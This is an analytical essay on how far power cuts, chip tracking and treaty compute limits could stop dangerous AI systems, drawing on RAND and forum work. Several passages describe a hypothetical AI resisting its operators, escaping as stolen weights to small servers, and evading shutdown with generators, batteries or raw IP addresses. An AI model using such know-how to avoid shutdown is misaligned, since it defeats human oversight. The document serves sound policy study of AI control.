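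An enrichment plant is easier to trace than an AI system, because even an efficient plant needs uranium and specialised machinery, whose suppliers and shipments investigators can follow. A finished AI model is a file that anyone can copy, and although it needs chips to run, the most advanced AI chips are ordinary commercial products that companies buy by the million. Enrichment also became more efficient more slowly. It improved about fifty-fold through a single change of technology that took decades to spread. At the rates projected for training, the power needed for a fixed AI capability would fall fifty-fold in less than three years.

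## What is left of the power cut as a check

People who want to use electricity to control AI mostly have large sites in mind, and they have a good case for those sites. *There May Be Powerful AI Safety Levers in the Energy Sector* (May 2026) makes that case most fully. Its author, a former wind-energy professional who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Benevolent_Rain, also wrote the forum post on large-scale inference. The author discloses that a language model helped draft the essay, and says that 80% of the text came from the model by one way of counting, but the ideas and structure did not.

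### Electricity as a safety lever

People can copy models and smuggle chips, but a site that draws hundreds of megawatts needs land, transformers, cooling and a grid connection. Benevolent_Rain argues that these needs make the site easier to see, set conditions for, and interrupt.

Governments already attach conditions to power for data centres. Ireland requires new ones to provide their own generation. Singapore is allocating at least 200 MW of new data-centre capacity through applications, with more available to projects that use innovative green energy. A safety authority could add another condition, such as a tested shutdown procedure, without requiring the grid operator to judge whether any model was safe.

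Interruption has precedents too. Hydro-Québec can make its blockchain customers cut demand to 5% of their recent peak, on two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1 GW at critical times. Two hours' notice works for protecting a grid but is slow for stopping an AI system, because a terabyte of weights can be copied to another site over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 15 minutes.

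Large data centres also have batteries and generators, and some are building their own gas plants, so cutting the grid supply may leave the computers running. The essay therefore recommends that any rules cover private generation and the manual breakers inside the building. Those breakers are meant for fires and electrical accidents, and they turn off everything on a circuit, including any hospital or banking services that share the site.

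Benevolent_Rain suggests that physical controls could delay an AI system that resists its operators, because it would have to secure fuel, cooling and cooperative staff before it could act safely. This is plausible for a system that needs a campus, but a single accomplice with an ordinary electricity contract could supply most of what a copy running on one 17 kW server needs. Benevolent_Rain acknowledges that physical controls are weakest where dangerous systems become cheap, distributed or hidden, and lists efficiency gains among the ways around them, but does not estimate when that will happen.

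### New capabilities start at large sites

Falling power needs would matter less if new dangers always appeared first at the largest developers. Pilz and colleagues give a simple model of why they usually should. An investment of i dollars buys b = f_h(i) operations, where f_h is the price performance of the hardware. Those operations produce a model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a is the efficiency of the algorithms. Together they give

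p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)

and f_c improves every year. The same improvement causes both the access effect, which helps small developers catch up with old models, and the performance effect, which helps large ones build better models.

The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that all developers benefit equally from each improvement, and that they use only models they have trained themselves. The following example uses megawatts instead of dollars. Suppose three developers each train for 100 days, on 200 MW, 10 MW and 1 MW, and combined efficiency improves 4.2-fold a year. The table shows how much power it would take to match each developer's result with today's methods and chips. A dangerous capability, X, appears at 200 MW by this measure, and a worse one, Y, at 4,000 MW.

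| Years from now | 200 MW developer | 10 MW developer | 1 MW developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200, reaches X | 10 | 1 |
| 2.1 | 4,000, reaches Y | 200, reaches X | 20 |
| 3.7 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 200, reaches X |
| 4.2 | 80,000 | 4,000, reaches Y | 400 |
| 5.8 | 800,000 | 40,000 | 4,000, reaches Y |

For the first 2.1 years, only the largest developer has X, and the authorities know which building to disconnect. By the time the 10 MW developer has X, the largest has moved on to Y. The gap between the largest and smallest stays at 200-fold. If the largest developer's power use also grew at the recent rate of 2.1-fold a year, the gap would reach about 3,000-fold by the time the smallest developer had X.

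In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before many others can reproduce a capability the "critical period". They want leading companies to warn governments as soon as they find a dangerous capability, so that defences are ready before the critical period ends.

In practice the critical period could be much shorter than the table suggests, mainly because the third assumption often fails. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four to seven months, and anyone with a large server can run them. The period therefore lasts only months for someone willing to use another developer's model, and theft could end it on the first day. Pilz and colleagues also warn that developers who do not test rigorously may overlook a danger until the model is in wide use, so part of the period may pass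 before anyone knows it has begun.

Some dangerous systems may never need a large site, even at first. Pilz and colleagues cite a figure of only about 10^20 FLOP for training AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. One H100 working at 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish that in about three days. Specialised biological models of this size could conceivably help with weapons, and cutting power to large sites would do little to prevent their training.

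### When one copy is enough

The largest developers' lead protects other people only if the danger is relative, meaning that it depends on how a system compares with the systems defending against it. The lead does not protect them from an absolute danger, which is one where a single sufficiently capable copy can do the damage no matter what systems others have.

Designing a pathogen or a poison may be an absolute danger. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model of toxicity may not find a cure for an agent that a weaker model designed. If so, the protection from large sites in the example lasts only until the first hostile developer reaches X, and a 3,000-fold lead does not extend it. Other obstacles may remain, since someone still has to make the substance, and DNA synthesis companies can screen their orders.

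The danger from attacks on computer systems seems to depend more on how attackers' capabilities compare with defenders'. A 1 MW site runs about 400 agents at full speed, while a 1 GW campus could run about 400,000, probably with a better model. Defenders could use that advantage to find and repair weaknesses before the smaller group finds them. But repairs protect only the machines whose owners install them, and an attacker may need only one unrepaired machine.

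More resources do not always favour the defender. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military cases in which higher spending helped the defence in ground warfare but the attack in missile warfare. Defenders could also reach a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful for the task. Their only advantage would then be running more agents, although 400,000 agents against 400 is still a large advantage.

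*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum essay on a RAND paper, considers the extreme case of relative danger, in which defences could stop a superintelligent system whenever it tried to do harm. Even openly released AI would then no longer threaten humanity's survival, and nobody would need to find every small site. The essay acknowledges in its title that such defences would be hard to build. They would also have to work against absolute dangers.

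A power cut that switches off 90% of the hostile computing capacity helps against a relative danger, but the remaining 10% may be enough to pose an absolute one.

### A system at one known site

Suppose every copy of a dangerous system is at one 200 MW site. A targeted power cut would stop it within seconds, provided somebody opened the breakers downstream of the batteries and generators. The weights would still be on the disks, so inspectors would need control of the building before the power came back.

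A site of that size holds about 145,000 H100s. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour for each, cutting its power for a day would cost about $7 million, which is modest for a national emergency. Other customers in the building would also lose their services. Benevolent_Rain proposes that operators sort workloads in advance by whether they can be interrupted, which would make that loss smaller and easier to predict.

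A regional blackout would be much worse, because the campus would switch to its generators while homes and hospitals around it lost power. In February 2021, the Texas grid operator cut off more than 10,000 MW of demand during a winter storm to save the rest of the grid. The cold and the outages together killed more than 200 people.

Keeping the power on costs nothing at first and leaves the decision to software controls and the site's staff, which may be reasonable when the evidence is weak. In this case, though, the authorities should be willing to cut the power on fairly thin evidence, because a false alarm costs a few million dollars a day, while a finished run or an escaped copy can't be undone.

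Commercial models rarely fit the description, however. Vox points out that systems such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. The developer knows where these sites are, so a targeted power cut is still possible, but it would have to reach them all at nearly the same time and would take the service away from every user.

### Copied weights at one unknown site

If someone has stolen the weights and is running them on one server in an ordinary building, disconnecting the original campus would prevent further theft but would not stop the copy. It could also do harm, because defenders may rely on models running at that campus to counter the copy.

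Once investigators find the building, cutting power to it alone is cheap and easy. The server draws about as much power as 14 average American homes, and police could carry it away instead of cutting the power. The hard part is finding it, and electricity records are little help with a load this small.

A regional blackout would cut grid power to the building without anyone having to find it. If the region draws 10,000 MW, the server accounts for less than two millionths of that, so almost all the power lost would be other users'. The server might also keep running, because a diesel generator can supply its 17 kW on about five litres of fuel an hour.

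In principle, a series of short outages could find the site. If the system is visibly active online, a utility could cut power to half of the local lines, see whether the activity stops, and keep halving the group that must contain the site. Fourteen rounds could isolate one line among 10,000. But running a 17 kW server through a ten-minute outage takes less than 3 kWh, which a home battery can store, so the method would work only against an operator who had not anticipated it.

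Without a power cut, the authorities have to rely on defending the system's likely targets, tracing its network traffic and money, and finding out who bought the hardware. This may be enough against a relative danger, but the main opportunity to stop an absolute one was to prevent the theft. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) accordingly urges governments to protect model weights better.

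### Many small sites

When hostile systems run at many sites, targeted power cuts are likely to remove only part of their capacity. If investigators find each site with a probability of 95%, they have a 36% chance of finding all of 20 sites and less than a 1% chance of finding all of 100. Removing 90% of the hostile capacity would still be a real success against a danger that depends on relative capacity, but the gain would not last. If efficiency in running agents improves 3.6-fold a year, after about 22 months the surviving sites would do as much work as the whole group did before the cuts, even without new chips.

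Regional power cuts would have to extend across borders to reach all the sites, and each site could keep a generator. The most detailed study of a government's other options is Vermeer (2025), *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for the research organisation RAND. It concerns an AI system that has spread around the world and threatens human survival or the continuity of the US government. Vermeer leaves out power cuts to individual data centres because they are too local to counter such a system. He says that where authorities can identify the targets, cutting power to a cluster or a region would probably be better than the drastic options he examines.

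The first of those is close to a worldwide blackout. Nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere send out an electromagnetic pulse that induces damaging voltages in electronics and can cripple power lines. Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Even then, a windowless building with metal walls weakens the field tenfold, and large data centres may well be better shielded than the homes and offices around them. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war. People would also lose the electricity and communications they needed to deal with any surviving copies.

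Shutting down the internet would separate the sites without anyone having to find them. One way is to disable the root servers of the domain name system, which turns website names into numerical addresses. Nine of the 12 organisations that operate them have their headquarters in the United States. But other servers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI system could use the numerical addresses directly. Physical disconnection would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. Vermeer adds that a shutdown could at best contain the system. Each copy would keep running, and people would have to coordinate the search for the copies without the internet.

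Vermeer's third option is software that spreads by itself, either to use up the computing capacity that the hostile system needs or to find its copies and delete them. This would be more selective than a blackout, but it is speculative and the software could itself escape control. He concludes that no existing tool is a reliable answer, and that preventing such a situation matters more than planning to end it.

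The case for leaving the power on during an investigation is stronger here than at a known site, because investigators may not know who is responsible. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Properly attributing the attack emerged as a key need because the international response depended on it.

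### Tracking chips instead of watts

Other checks weaken more slowly than the power cut, because they don't require anyone to recognise a building. Koopmanschap and Barten split the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding hidden chips. They expect only the third to become unworkable as dangerous systems shrink.

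New chips are the easiest to follow because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron are the only producers of this high-bandwidth memory, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. The records would reveal a missing chip whether it belonged to a group of ten or ten thousand. If the tracking failed, governments could halt production at a handful of plants.

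Koopmanschap and Barten accept that small thefts of chips in transit would become more useful as dangerous systems need fewer chips. Secret chip factories could also become feasible if older, simpler chips were good enough. These factories would still be bigger and easier to find than the computing sites they supplied.

Controls can be built into the chips themselves. Under one proposal, firmware would let a chip work only while it has a valid licence, which the owner has to keep renewing. Refusing to renew the licence would have much the same effect as cutting the power, and it would work even if nobody knew where the chip was. The scheme requires new chips with secure firmware, and a determined owner may find a way around it.

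Tracking also has a lower limit. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only AI accelerators, and leave open whether ordinary graphics cards and processors could also be used to break an agreement. A gaming card can already run models that match the previous year's frontier models on short tasks. Once a dangerous capability can run on gaming hardware, tracking every AI accelerator will no longer cover it.

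### Limits in proposed agreements

Four of the agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set widely different numerical limits. Scher and colleagues (November 2025) drafted the strictest, an agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The others, all from 2025, are Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan for a global "pause button", *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The table converts their limits into power, assuming that each H100 draws 1 to 1.4 kW, with the 1.4 kW figure used for training runs.

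| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Power for a 100-day run of that size | Oversight of hardware begins at | Power of that hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 0.4 MW | 16 H100s | 16–22 kW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | 4 MW | no figure | no figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 400 MW | 10^17 FLOP/s | 100–140 kW |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 400 MW | 10^18 FLOP/s | 1–1.4 MW |

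*A Narrow Path* also bans any single installation faster than 10^19 FLOP/s, a speed that would draw 10 to 14 MW, and *Keep the Future Human* sets that ceiling ten times higher. A government could probably enforce limits of this size through satellites, building permits and utilities if the operator was not hiding carefully. Each proposal also requires a licence at a hundredth of its ceiling. To enforce that, a government would need its utilities' records and some way to tell computers from other electrical loads, such as refrigeration.

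Governments could not enforce the limit of 16 H100s by monitoring electricity use, because that many chips might draw less power than a single restaurant. Scher and colleagues rely instead on gathering chips into monitored buildings. If each of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips did the work of one H100, splitting them into groups of 16 would create nearly 1.3 million sites to inspect, compared with about 200 for groups of 100,000. The strict limit is practical only if governments first get most owners to stop keeping their own chips.

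The limit of 16 chips works well against training. Sixteen chips would need 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring of training runs begins under the draft, half a year to reach the separate ban on further training at 10^23, and about five years to reach the main ban. The limit does much less to stop someone running a finished model. Eight H100s, half the limit, can hold a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter. Even the strictest proposal would therefore allow someone to run one copy of a large model on about 10 kW, before cooling.

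If a fixed capability takes a third as much computation each year as the year before, the thousandfold gap between the strictest and loosest bans is equivalent to a little over six years of progress. A limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^24 in that time to keep covering the same capability, so a treaty with a fixed limit would gradually become less effective.

### Cost, surveillance and chips already sold

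Lower limits increase the number of people who could break them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to make enforcement more expensive. If one inspector could oversee ten groups of 16 chips, nearly 1.3 million groups would require about 126,000 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, has roughly 2,500 staff in total. Gathering the chips together would reduce the number of inspectors needed, but universities, hospitals and small companies would lose direct control of their computers. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these legal and commercial conflicts out of their analysis and acknowledge that such conflicts may defeat an agreement before any technical limit does.

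Surveillance is the harder objection to answer, because making the method more useful also makes it more intrusive. A rule for 200 MW sites affects few companies. A search for 100 kW sites means examining the electricity records of millions of ordinary businesses, and a search for single servers would extend to homes. Benevolent_Rain warns that governments could use disclosure and emergency powers for censorship, political control or favours to chosen companies, and proposes clear triggers, time limits, logs and later review. Those safeguards are realistic for a few hundred large sites, but it is hard to see how anyone would apply them to a search of every commercial building in a country.

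Chips already sold are the biggest gap in any system that tracks new ones. Outsiders can name the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the rest, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If those were similar to H100s, they would draw 1 to 1.4 GW in total, and eight of them would be enough for one copy of a large model.

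Tracking would at least stop that hidden stock from growing, and its chips would gradually fail, but better algorithms would let the surviving chips do more. Suppose a tenth of the chips fail every year while the computation needed for a fixed capability falls threefold. What the stock can do would then grow about 2.7 times each year, and after five years the surviving chips could do more than 140 times as much as the whole stock can today. Finding the old chips is therefore most valuable in the first years of an agreement, while they can still do relatively little.
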